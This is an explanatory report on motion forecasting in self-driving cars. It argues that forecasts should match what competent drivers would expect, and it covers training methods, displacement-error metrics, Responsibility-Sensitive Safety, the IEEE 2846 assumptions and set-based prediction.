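# Human-consistent motion prediction as a safety property of self-driving cars

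## How a self-driving car forecasts what others will do

Motion prediction, or forecasting, estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, usually three to eight. A self-driving car needs these estimates because steering and braking take time, and a gap that is open now may have closed by the time the car reaches it. Early systems extended each vehicle's present speed and direction, or chose from a hand-written list of manoeuvres. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, traces the move to neural networks to the arrival of large public recordings of traffic. These networks can score well without making human-consistent forecasts, which are forecasts that competent drivers would accept as possible and likely. This happens because of how engineers train and test the networks.

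### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car is approaching a junction on a green light, in a country that drives on the right, and plans to go straight. An oncoming car has stopped in the middle of the junction with its left indicator on. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the side street that car would turn into.

Perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and speed. It follows each object from moment to moment to form a track. The forecasting model uses the tracks and a map to predict possible futures, such as an oncoming car waiting or turning across the self-driving car's lane. The planner then picks the self-driving car's path and speed, perhaps slowing in case the other car turns. Control software converts that plan into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats many times a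 second.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) write the two middle steps as functions in *Measuring What Matters*. A predictor $P$ maps the scene $s$ to forecast paths, $\hat\tau = P(s)$, and a planner $\pi$ maps the scene and the forecasts to the car's own path, $\tau^{\text{ego}} = \pi(s, \hat\tau)$. A forecasting error can do harm only by changing the car's own path, so the same error can be harmless in one scene and serious in another.

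The steps in this chain are less distinct in real systems. End-to-end systems train a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path, although according to Yao the competitive ones typically keep forecasting as an explicit step inside the network. The American robotaxi company Waymo describes such a system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One large model, trained end to end, still produces recognisable objects and road maps as intermediate outputs, and a single component both forecasts other road users' movements and generates the car's path. A separate onboard layer then checks that path. Motional, another developer, used to feed its forecasts into a rule-based planner. Kapania's *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that the company now extends the same models to propose paths for the car itself.

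The chain also runs in only one direction, even though the oncoming driver is watching the self-driving car too. Some models therefore make plan-conditioned forecasts, which estimate what others will do if the car carries out a given plan.

### What goes in and what comes out

Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, state the task as a function from observations of the last $T_h$ seconds to a probability distribution over the next $T_f$ seconds:

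$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

The two benchmarks that researchers use most are the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Argoverse 2. In the Waymo dataset, a model sees 1.1 seconds of past motion and predicts the next 8 seconds. In Argoverse 2, it sees 5 seconds and predicts 6. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo recordings. Each track gives an object's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second. The map shows lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps, along with the state of each traffic light and the lanes it controls. The paper's list of track features doesn't include turn signals, so a model trained on them would have to predict the oncoming car's motion without its indicator. Company systems can use more inputs, and Kapania considers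 turn signals one of the vital ones.

Ettinger and colleagues also measured how much each input improves the forecasts. With past tracks alone, the best of a simple network's six forecasts for a vehicle was on average 2.63 metres from the recorded path over 8 seconds. Adding the map and the interactions between road users cut this error to 1.36 metres, and adding traffic lights cut it only slightly further, to 1.34 metres. Red lights matter a great deal to human drivers, but they have little effect on this average because many of the scenes have no traffic light.

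A forecast has to cover more than one possible future. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle paused at a stop sign, which may go straight or turn. A planner must allow for both. Researchers call each possible future a mode. A typical model outputs several modes, usually six on benchmarks, and each is a path with a probability and a margin of uncertainty around every point.

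### Training on the one future that happened

A recording shows only one future for each scene. If the oncoming car waited, the recording doesn't show the turn it could have made. A model has to learn that possibility from other scenes in which a car did turn.

The usual training method is winner-take-all. The model produces its $K$ paths, the training program finds the one closest to the recorded path $y$, and it corrects that one. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, the loss for one example is

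$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat p_{k^*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}\!\left(y_t \mid \hat y_{k^*,t},\, \Sigma_{k^*,t}\right), \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert \hat y_k - y \rVert$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the probability of mode $k$, $\hat y_{k,t}$ its position at time $t$ and $\Sigma_{k,t}$ its uncertainty. Minimising the sum draws the winning path towards the recording. Minimising the first term raises the winner's probability, and because the probabilities add up to one, the others fall. The losing paths themselves stay where they were, however absurd or sensible they are.

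Engineers use winner-take-all training because modes that are all fitted at once tend to collapse into near-copies of one another. But Wu and colleagues show that this training behaves much like k-means clustering, which divides data into however many groups the user requests. Models often start with 64 modes, so a single manoeuvre such as driving straight on is split among many of them, and almost identical paths can have quite different probabilities. Developers then cut the 64 down to five or six for the planner. If they keep the most probable ones, they may retain only a small share of the total probability and lose a common behaviour altogether, but keeping too many improbable ones may make the car brake abruptly and unnecessarily.

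Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, instead trained a model to give the recorded future a high probability under all its modes together. The model reached the best published scores on the Waymo benchmark, which is some evidence against the warning about collapse. But this evidence is narrow, because the results come only from Waymo data and the best-performing version tended to overfit in preliminary runs on Argoverse 2.

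### One road user at a time, or the whole scene

Suppose a model forecasts each road user separately, giving the oncoming car a 40 per cent chance of turning now and the pedestrian a 50 per cent chance of stepping into the side street. A planner that multiplies these gets a 20 per cent chance that both happen at once, but in reality the driver would nearly always wait for the pedestrian. Separate forecasts like these, which the literature calls marginal forecasts, can each be reasonable and still greatly overstate the chance of a collision when multiplied together.

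Each mode of a joint forecast describes the whole scene. In one, the car turns and the pedestrian waits; in another, the pedestrian crosses and the car waits. Joint forecasting is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of road users. If each has six modes, two road users have 36 combinations and ten have about 60 million. Benchmarks keep the problem small. Waymo's interactive task, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes it, requires a model to predict six weighted joint futures for just two interacting road users, while 46 per cent of the scenes that Ettinger and colleagues collected contain more than 32 road users.

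Joint training helps mainly with forecasts further ahead in time. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same basic network twice, once to forecast vehicles jointly and once to forecast each one separately, and tested both versions on interacting vehicles. Both had an error of 0.65 metres at 3 seconds. At 8 seconds, the error was 3.81 metres for the joint version and 4.16 metres for the separate one.

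### Displacement error and the direction of a mistake

Nearly all of these comparisons rest on displacement error, the distance between forecast and recorded positions. For a single forecast $\hat y$ over $T$ time steps, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T\rVert$$

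When a model offers $K$ forecasts, benchmarks usually score only the closest:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{k,t} - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_{k}\lVert \hat y_{k,T} - y_T\rVert$$

Miss rate is the share of $N$ road users for whom no forecast ends close enough to the truth. With a fixed radius $r$, which is 2 metres in Argoverse 2,

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\min_k \lVert \hat y_{i,k,T} - y_{i,T}\rVert > r\right]$$

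The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For joint forecasts, the minimum applies once to the whole scene, so a model gets no credit for combining accurate parts of different predicted futures.

Best-of-$K$ scores are generous because they count only a model's best guess. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE keeps improving as a model makes more guesses, whatever probabilities it attaches to them. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports average error instead, on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which forecast will be best. The choice of score also changes which forecasts look good. Knoche and colleagues selected six forecasts from one trained model in two ways. The set selected for low distance error had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a miss rate of 12 per cent. Selecting for coverage instead worsened the minFDE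 to 1.33 metres but lowered the miss rate to 9 per cent.

None of these formulas uses the self-driving car's position. For example, suppose a self-driving car and an oncoming car, each 1.9 metres wide, are driving at 10 metres per second on a straight road with two 3-metre lanes. Each is in the middle of its lane, so they will pass with 1.1 metres between their sides. One forecast puts the oncoming car 1 metre too far along its lane, and another puts it 1 metre too far sideways, towards the self-driving car. Both errors are constant for simplicity. The table gives coordinates in metres, first along the lane and then across it.

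| | Position after 1, 2 and 3 s | ADE | FDE | Miss at 2 m? | Gap when passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | (10, 0), (20, 0), (30, 0) | – | – | – | 1.1 m |
| Error along the lane | (11, 0), (21, 0), (31, 0) | 1 m | 1 m | No | 1.1 m |
| Error across the lane | (10, 1), (20, 1), (30, 1) | 1 m | 1 m | No | 0.1 m |

If the error is along the lane, the model forecasts that the cars will meet a twentieth of a second too early, and the planner doesn't need to respond. An error across the lane gives the planner reason to brake or swerve on a clear road. If instead the oncoming car drifts 1 metre over and the model forecasts that it will stay in the middle of its lane, the error is still 1 metre, but the planner keeps the car on a course that leaves a gap of 10 centimetres between the two cars.

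Researchers have known for years that ADE and FDE ignore how a forecasting error affects the self-driving car's planning. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) presents two forecasts with identical ADE and FDE, one of which veers into the self-driving car's intended path. It proposes a score that weights errors by their effect on planning, under which the veering forecast is 25 per cent worse. *LMR* (2023) instead measures distance along lanes, since a sideways error can place a vehicle in the opposing lane. Waymo's own miss rate sets separate limits for errors along and across the direction of travel. This only partly solves the problem, because it treats a sideways error towards the self-driving car the same as one towards the verge.

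### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

All the scores above come from open-loop testing, in which researchers compare a model's output with a recording. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, but the model's output cannot change what happens next. It also tends to use unusually clean data. The Waymo tracks, for example, come from offline software that uses later sensor readings to correct earlier ones, which a moving car cannot do.

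In closed-loop testing the car drives, usually in a simulator, and the scene responds. Suppose the recorded car slowed down at the junction and the oncoming driver took this as an invitation to turn. If the planner under test keeps its speed instead, a fixed recording would still send the other car across the tested car's path, whereas a responsive simulation can let the other driver wait. Da and colleagues score the resulting drive with a function $R(\tau^{\text{ego}}, s)$ that combines collisions, comfort and travel time, so a forecasting error counts according to its effect on the car's driving.

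The two kinds of test can disagree. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares a driving model's planned paths with the paths that humans took. The median distance between them was 1.2 metres in simulated drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in drives that the model completed, so closeness to a recorded human path did not guarantee a safe drive. However, the collisions may have happened in tighter traffic, where all paths lie close together, and these are the car's own plans rather than forecasts of what others will do.

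Closed-loop results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator in which the car can leave the recorded route and engineers can change what other road users do. The company derives its driving system and its simulator from the same underlying model, so a gap in how that model represents human driving could appear in both and go unnoticed. Waymo also trains the driving system on events from its driverless trips, which should expose some of these gaps.

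### Current designs

Most leading forecasting models are now transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They represent each road user and each piece of road as a list of numbers and use a mechanism called attention to compute how relevant each item is to every other. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of items, so busy junctions require much more of it. Designs differ in how they produce forecasts. Many produce all their modes in one step. Autoregressive models build a forecast piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, and Yao warns that small early mistakes can grow as the forecast continues. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it into a complete scene. They suit joint forecasts well, but they attach no explicit probability to the scenes they generate, so a planner cannot directly read off how likely a dangerous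 scene is.

Developers are also making the models larger. Over about a year, according to Kapania, Motional increased its training data 40-fold and the capacity of its on-board model five-fold. The extra data and better data selection improved the company's measures of ride comfort by nearly 50 per cent, though comfort is not the same as safety. The larger models also increased the risk of unrealistic forecasts, such as predicting that a car would parallel-park when it was only slowing for a stop sign. Motional no longer releases a new model just because its average displacement error is lower. It also tests how early its models anticipate events such as another vehicle cutting in.

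## Why forecasts should agree with what people know about driving

The car in Motional's example was slowing for a stop sign, and most drivers would have known that it was not about to parallel-park. A forecast is human-consistent when competent drivers viewing the same scene would agree that the predicted behaviour is possible and that the model's estimate of its likelihood is roughly right. The argument for making this a safety requirement has three premises: planners act on forecasts, average error doesn't penalise absurd forecasts in proportion to their danger, and people share knowledge that would rule out many of these forecasts. Published work supports each premise, but the step from them to a separate safety requirement is this report's reconstruction.

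### From forecasts to a safety requirement

A planner that works as its engineers intended can still produce a bad plan if the forecast is wrong. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, warn that a car acting on false predictions may behave in annoying or even unsafe ways. Wrong forecasts played a part in crashes involving Cruise and Zoox robotaxis. But Wang and colleagues point out that a better forecasting model may not improve the whole system, especially if engineers develop and test it in isolation from the planner.

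Average error is a poor guide to which mistakes are dangerous, partly because a rare mistake barely changes the average. Suppose a model makes 10,000 forecasts, each 1 metre off. If one of them instead places a stationary car 21 metres from its true position, in the self-driving car's path, the average error rises by only 2 millimetres. A second model that is always 1.01 metres off never makes such an absurd forecast, yet it would rank lower on average error.

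Small errors can be dangerous too, like the 1-metre sideways error in the earlier example of two cars passing. Siebinga and colleagues add that a forecast can be close to the true path and still show the driver hitting a car in the next lane.

*Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) gives examples from a trained model, AgentFormer. At two complex junctions with few other road users, the model's forecasts led to crashes, although its average scores would have passed as acceptable. The researchers chose these scenes as extreme cases, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

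Average error can also hide whether a model has learned ordinary driving habits. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, compared three models on recordings from two American highways. The model with the lowest error (4.5 metres after 5 seconds, against 5.6 and 6.2 metres for the others) also predicted the fewest lane changes by highway drivers when another vehicle was merging. All three models missed many of these lane changes. The researchers conclude that it makes little sense to ask what average error is low enough.

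People can recognise many bad forecasts because they share a general understanding of traffic. Yao attributes this understanding to social interaction and traffic rules, and notes that a driver who is new to a city can still predict how others will join a highway or go round a roundabout. Some of this knowledge is easy to turn into a test. Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction*, counted how often the model DenseTNT forecast that a vehicle would travel against the traffic. Almost 7 per cent of its forecasts were of this kind, in recordings where about 91 per cent of the vehicles went straight on. A few might describe real overtaking, but most drivers would presumably dismiss the rest.

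If the three premises hold, a low average error cannot show that a model is safe, and comparing its forecasts with shared knowledge can reveal dangers that the average hides. Siebinga and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they call for developers to compare a driver model with natural human driving before putting it in a car. Developers would first check that the model chooses the manoeuvres people choose, then that it carries them out with similar safety margins. When they tested a driver model copied from an earlier published system, Siebinga and colleagues found that it chose the right manoeuvre in only 40 per cent of its predictions.

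Siebinga and colleagues allow that a model can be "good enough" despite large departures from human behaviour, provided the car drives safely with it. In that case engineers could test the driving directly and treat human-consistency as optional. The researchers say developers should still measure the departures, because someone may later reuse the model in a system that tolerates them less well.

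Another reason to check the forecasts themselves, again a reconstruction, is that a recording shows only one future. If an oncoming driver happened to wait, a model that gave the driver no chance of turning looks perfect, and so does a planner that relied on it. A person looking at the scene can see that the driver might have turned. Engineers could add the turn in a simulator, but only if they already knew that people sometimes make it. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) make the related point that training a model doesn't reveal which aspects of human behaviour matter most for a safe interaction, and that nobody can tell whether the model is fit for purpose until researchers have worked that out.

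### What drivers do, what they should do and what to be ready for

The consensus about driving includes people's habits, rules and common ways of breaking those rules. It can therefore mean what drivers usually do, what they ought to do, or what a competent driver would be ready for. This distinction is a reconstruction, but official British advice illustrates it. For example, a self-driving car might be waiting to pull out of a side road in Britain, where traffic keeps left, as another car approaches from the right with its left indicator on. The Highway Code's *Using the road* tells drivers not to assume that the approaching car will turn. *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, also in the Code, explains that the other driver may not have cancelled the indicator.

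| What the approaching car might do | Do drivers usually do this? | Should they? | Would a competent driver be ready for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, as its indicator suggests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arrive slightly above the speed limit, on a road where most drivers speed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drive straight on with its indicator flashing | No | No | Yes |
| Swerve off the road at the waiting car for no visible reason | No | No | No |

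A model that gives the turn a probability of 100 per cent agrees with what drivers usually do and should do, but if the self-driving car pulls out on that basis, the other car may hit it. A model that predicts that every car will stay within the speed limit agrees only with the rules, so it overestimates the time available for pulling out.

Rules are also hard to use as a standard because many need interpretation. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the British rule that an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in, which leaves the driver to judge when that is.

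For safety, forecasts most need to cover what a competent driver would be ready for. This includes dangerous but plausible behaviour, which is unlikely but would cause a crash if ignored. Some standards similarly require driving systems to allow for reasonably foreseeable behaviour. Knowing what drivers usually do still helps to estimate how probable each future is.

### Missed dangers and false threats

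A forecast can leave out a danger that people would foresee, such as the car with the forgotten indicator, and this can lead directly to a collision. It can also confidently predict a threat that people would doubt, such as a car driving steadily in the opposite lane being about to swerve across the line. The self-driving car may then brake hard, and the vehicle behind may run into it.

Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fatality-Aware Benchmark of Probabilistic Reaction Prediction*, call the effects of these mistakes non-defensiveness and conservatism, and give each its own score. Suppose a model assigns probability $P_j$ to each motion $j$ that another driver might make. Each motion also has a criticality $\mathrm{Cr}_j$, which is higher the sooner it would bring the two vehicles together. If $g$ is the motion that actually happened, the scores for one scene, leaving out a scaling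 factor, are

$$\mathcal{D} \propto \sum_{j:\,\mathrm{Cr}_j < \mathrm{Cr}_g} (\mathrm{Cr}_g - \mathrm{Cr}_j)\,P_j^2, \qquad \mathcal{C} \propto \sum_{j:\,\mathrm{Cr}_j > \mathrm{Cr}_g} (\mathrm{Cr}_j - \mathrm{Cr}_g)\,P_j^2$$

The non-defensiveness score $\mathcal{D}$ rises when the model gives high probability to motions less dangerous than the real one, and the conservatism score $\mathcal{C}$ rises when it gives high probability to more dangerous ones.

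Zhan and colleagues tested three models on 708 samples of vehicles merging from a highway ramp, with four possible reactions by the driver already on the highway. A neural network had the best Brier score, a standard measure of error in probabilities, at 0.110. A model trained by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers drivers' preferences from the way they drive, had the worst, at 0.182. Yet this model did better than the network on both non-defensiveness (0.070 against 0.130) and conservatism (0.018 against 0.049). Anyone choosing by the Brier score alone would therefore have picked a model that was worse on both kinds of failure. The researchers caution that the results apply only to the particular models they built, and ramp merging is a narrow test.

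These scores depend on what happened next rather than on what people could have foreseen, which is the basis of human-consistency. The difference matters most for rare dangers. If drivers do something dangerous in 1 of every 2,000 scenes of some type, a test on 708 independent scenes of that type has about a 70 per cent chance of containing no example of it. If the test contains none, a model that rules the behaviour out would score slightly better than one that sensibly allows for it.

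### Objections to the argument

Shared expectations are a reasonable standard for forecasts even though people often break the rules, because drivers know that others speed, forget their indicators and jump red lights. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) warns that assuming perfect obedience from other road users probably underestimates the risk. Bad decisions also follow patterns. A user study in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compared two models of drivers' choices. One assumed that people tend to choose the better option but make random errors, and the other also took account of their attitudes to risk. The second model predicted drivers' choices better, particularly the poor ones. However, the participants responded to a described driving scenario, and people may behave differently in real traffic.

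Customs also differ from place to place, and Wang and colleagues list shifting driving norms among the problems a model may face in a new area. For example, people drive on the right in Boston but on the left in Singapore. Developers therefore need to compare forecasts with what local drivers know, though not every difference in behaviour reflects a difference in custom. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for courtesy lane changes, in which a highway driver moves over to let someone merge. On US101, the rate of lane changes differed significantly depending on whether the two vehicles were due to reach the merging point at about the same time. The researchers found no significant difference on I-80 and attributed this to heavier congestion, which left less room to change lanes, so drivers on both highways may have been equally courteous. Even the US101 result is weak, because it was the only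 significant one among ten comparisons and its p-value was 0.037.

Shared beliefs can also be wrong. Zhan and colleagues describe a highway driver who resisted letting another vehicle merge for around 20 seconds. The gap between the cars opened, closed again and only later became wide enough. Anyone who took the first opening as a sign that the driver was giving way would have been mistaken, and no recording can show what the driver intended at each moment. It is therefore safer to check forecasts against knowledge of what drivers do than against guesses about what they intend, and to correct that knowledge using data. Siebinga and colleagues, for example, count any manoeuvre that appears in recordings of natural driving as acceptable for a model. Competent drivers' knowledge can also differ from most people's expectations. For example, the Highway Code warns that horse riders may take a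 different line from the one a driver would predict.

A model may also find real patterns that people miss, and a rule that deleted every surprising forecast would delete these too. Hawasly and colleagues describe a system that uses other vehicles' behaviour to estimate whether something is hidden from view. If a car's behaviour makes sense only if there is an unseen obstacle, the system raises its estimate that one is there. This reduced collisions in simulation. A driver might not think of the obstacle in time, but would accept the explanation afterwards. So when a forecast conflicts with the consensus, developers should investigate it before removing it. They can look for an explanation that people would accept and check whether similar forecasts come true in new recordings. This is easier when people can read the model. Hawasly and colleagues also describe GRIT, which forecasts drivers'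 goals using readable decision trees and was about as accurate as deep-learning methods in tests on four urban scenarios.

The most serious objection is that a model built to forecast good behaviour will omit dangers the planner needs to account for. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues eliminated wrong-way forecasts from DenseTNT's output by discarding destinations that were off the road or in lanes running against the vehicle's forecast heading. Most of the discarded forecasts were probably mistakes, but the filter would also discard a correct forecast that a driver was about to enter the oncoming lane to pass a parked van.

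Markkula and Dogar point out that such a model may reproduce people's smooth, sensible driving without reproducing their lapses. If the modelled car ahead never reacts late or brakes too hard, a self-driving car that relies on the model will not be defensive enough. This rules out defining human-consistency as good behaviour, but not defining it by what a competent driver would be ready for, because that definition requires the model to include lapses. Markkula and Dogar suggest that in simple cases, such as one car following another, it may be enough to use probability distributions that extend to unusually late reactions and hard braking.

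### Which futures to include and how likely to make them

A forecast could be required to match human judgement about which futures to include, how probable each one is, or both. There is a case for starting with inclusion, because a planner cannot prepare for a future that the forecast leaves out. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats safety as depending on the range of behaviours that the prediction and planning components consider, including abnormal ones. People can help identify these behaviours even if they are poor at estimating probabilities. A driver may not know whether a car signalling a turn has a 2 or 5 per cent chance of going straight on, but can still warn that it might.

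But a model could satisfy a rule about which movements to include by listing every conceivable one, and a car that planned for all of them would hardly move. Zhan and colleagues want a car to be defensive towards real threats without becoming conservative about improbable ones. That also requires some control over the probabilities the model assigns to each movement.

The probability of rare behaviour is hard to estimate precisely. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) lists the lowest failure probability that planners can guarantee with various models of human behaviour: 1 in 1,000 for models that use Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, 1 in 100 for those that treat people as rational with random errors, and 1 in 20 for Bayesian neural networks. The probability of a danger that arises once in tens of thousands of junctions is far below all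 of these limits.

A reasonable solution, again a reconstruction, is to use shared knowledge to decide which futures a forecast must include and roughly how probable each can be, and to use recorded traffic to set the exact probabilities. Based on shared knowledge, the forecast would have to include the signalling car going straight on, and would give a very low probability to a sudden swerve by a steady oncoming car. Developers would then check the model's calibration, which is whether events forecast at 5 per cent happen about 5 per cent of the time. If people's beliefs about common behaviour disagree with the recordings, developers should use the recordings, because they contain enough examples to trust. The forecast should still include rare and dangerous behaviour that competent drivers would be ready for, even if the recordings contain no example of it.

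## Formal rules and standards for reasonable behaviour

Competent drivers know that the car ahead may brake hard. A computer that checks a plan or a forecast needs numbers for how hard that car may brake and how soon the car behind will respond. Engineers and standards bodies have turned parts of the consensus about driving into formulas and numerical limits. Some describe how a self-driving car should behave, and others what it should expect from other people.

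### A formula for following distance

The best-known set of formal rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that test driving alone cannot establish safety. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the software. RSS instead starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Nobody could drive while preparing for the most extreme behaviour from everyone else, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others may behave.

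RSS expresses five common-sense rules in mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first rule gives a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\,\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

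Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The brackets with a plus sign turn any negative result into zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² behind and braking of at most 8 m/s² ahead. Then

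$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1.5 + \frac{23^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 - 25 = 62.6 \text{ metres}$$

The rear car covers 21.5 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it has reached 23 m/s, and it needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 62.6 metres. At 20 m/s, that is about 3.1 seconds of travel, well over the two-second gap that many drivers learn.

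Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never run into the car ahead, provided the assumptions hold. The rear car begins with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes too short, the car has $\rho$ seconds to respond, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The cars cannot collide in the meantime because the gap was just long enough for this response when the rule took effect. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too short. The car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the calculation quick in heavy traffic.

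*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the RSS rules for braking and accelerating prevent collisions. The researchers translated the verified model into Python code in a way that preserved the proof, and used the code to look for differences between the model and a driving simulation.

The proof does not apply if the front car reverses or brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. In the example, a front car that braked at 10 m/s² would stop in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that had kept exactly the required gap and responded as slowly and gently as the rule allows would hit it at about 6 m/s.

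### What developers must assume about others

The standards body IEEE addressed what to expect from other road users in its standard 2846, published in 2022. An overview from the working group, IEEE (2022), defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a set of common scenes, developers must consider a minimum list of assumptions about how others may move. When the car is following another road user, the assumption is an upper limit on how hard that road user will brake. When it is driving alongside one, the assumptions are limits on that road user's sideways speed and acceleration.

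These assumptions do not require everyone to obey the law. The scenes include drivers who ignore a signal at a junction, pedestrians who cross against a red light, and road users hidden behind a bus or a bend.

However, the overview gives the limits as symbols, such as $v_{\max}$ for maximum speed, and leaves developers to find the numbers, which can vary widely. The working group's companion review, *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), gives an average pedestrian speed of 1.5 m/s at one type of crossing. It also cites a maximum of 4.6 m/s from one study of people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s from other sources for someone running, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. At these speeds, a pedestrian would cover about 3, 9 and 25 metres in two seconds. A developer who used the average would fail to allow for people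 who run, but using the highest figure would mean treating a person standing well back from the kerb as a possible obstacle.

The standard, IEEE (2022), was still active in October 2026. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose and check the values. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment to the standard, then available as an approved draft, that covers more scenes and kinds of road user. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits on other road users' motion.

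### Every position someone could reach

Set-based prediction uses limits like these to compute a region containing every position another road user could occupy at each moment, rather than a few likely paths. Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have developed the method over several papers. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici explain that probabilities can show how likely a collision is but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free.

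*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) starts by using physical limits to bound where a car could be. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and can accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s², its centre must lie within 4 metres of the point 10 metres ahead after 1 second, within 16 metres of the point 20 metres ahead after 2 seconds, and within 36 metres of the point 30 metres ahead after 3 seconds. These regions grow so quickly that a self-driving car relying on physical limits alone would soon have nowhere to go.

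The method therefore adds traffic rules. By default, it assumes that other vehicles stay on the road, keep out of lanes meant for oncoming traffic, give way when they should, do not reverse and do not exceed 120 per cent of the speed limit. It also assumes that nobody cuts in dangerously close in front of the self-driving car. Each group of limits $i$ produces its own reachable region $R_i(t)$, which is deliberately too large rather than too small. The true set of acceptable positions $R(t)$ lies inside all of them:

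$$R(t) \subseteq \bigcap_i R_i(t)$$

The forecast is this overlap, and a planned path is safe if it never enters any road user's overlap. The method also places imaginary vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at the edges of the sensors' field of view, in case real ones are hidden there.

Removing forbidden positions can still leave forbidden behaviour. On a road with a no-passing sign, for example, a position ahead of a slow vehicle may be legal to occupy but reachable only by passing illegally. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a way to compute only the positions a driver can reach legally in such a scene.

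When a road user breaks a rule, the software drops or relaxes that rule for them. If a driver crosses into the oncoming lane, the forecast for that driver starts to include lanes in both directions. If a driver exceeds the assumed maximum speed, the software raises that maximum to the measured speed plus a margin. The predicted region then grows, leaving the self-driving car less space to drive in, according to *SPOT*, CommonRoad's web page for its prediction tool.

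This approach is weak in the moment before the software detects a violation. If a driver is about to run a red light, the forecast keeps that driver outside the junction until the self-driving car detects that they have entered it, and by then there may not be room to stop. Koschi and Althoff accept that a collision may be unavoidable if people depart from the forecast, but argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. Their method also lets developers switch off individual rules, but without the rule about giving way, the car would have to allow for every waiting driver pulling out in front of it.

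Koschi and Althoff measured how often the assumptions failed on four test drives along the same 17-kilometre route near Munich. The table shows how often the software had to relax some of these assumptions, as a percentage of the moving road users of each type that it detected.

| Assumption | Starting limit | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of motor vehicles | 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Speeding by motor vehicles | 120% of the speed limit | 0.21% |
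| Motor vehicles keep to permitted lanes and the road | – | 2.27% |
| Speed of pedestrians | 2 m/s | 5.83% |
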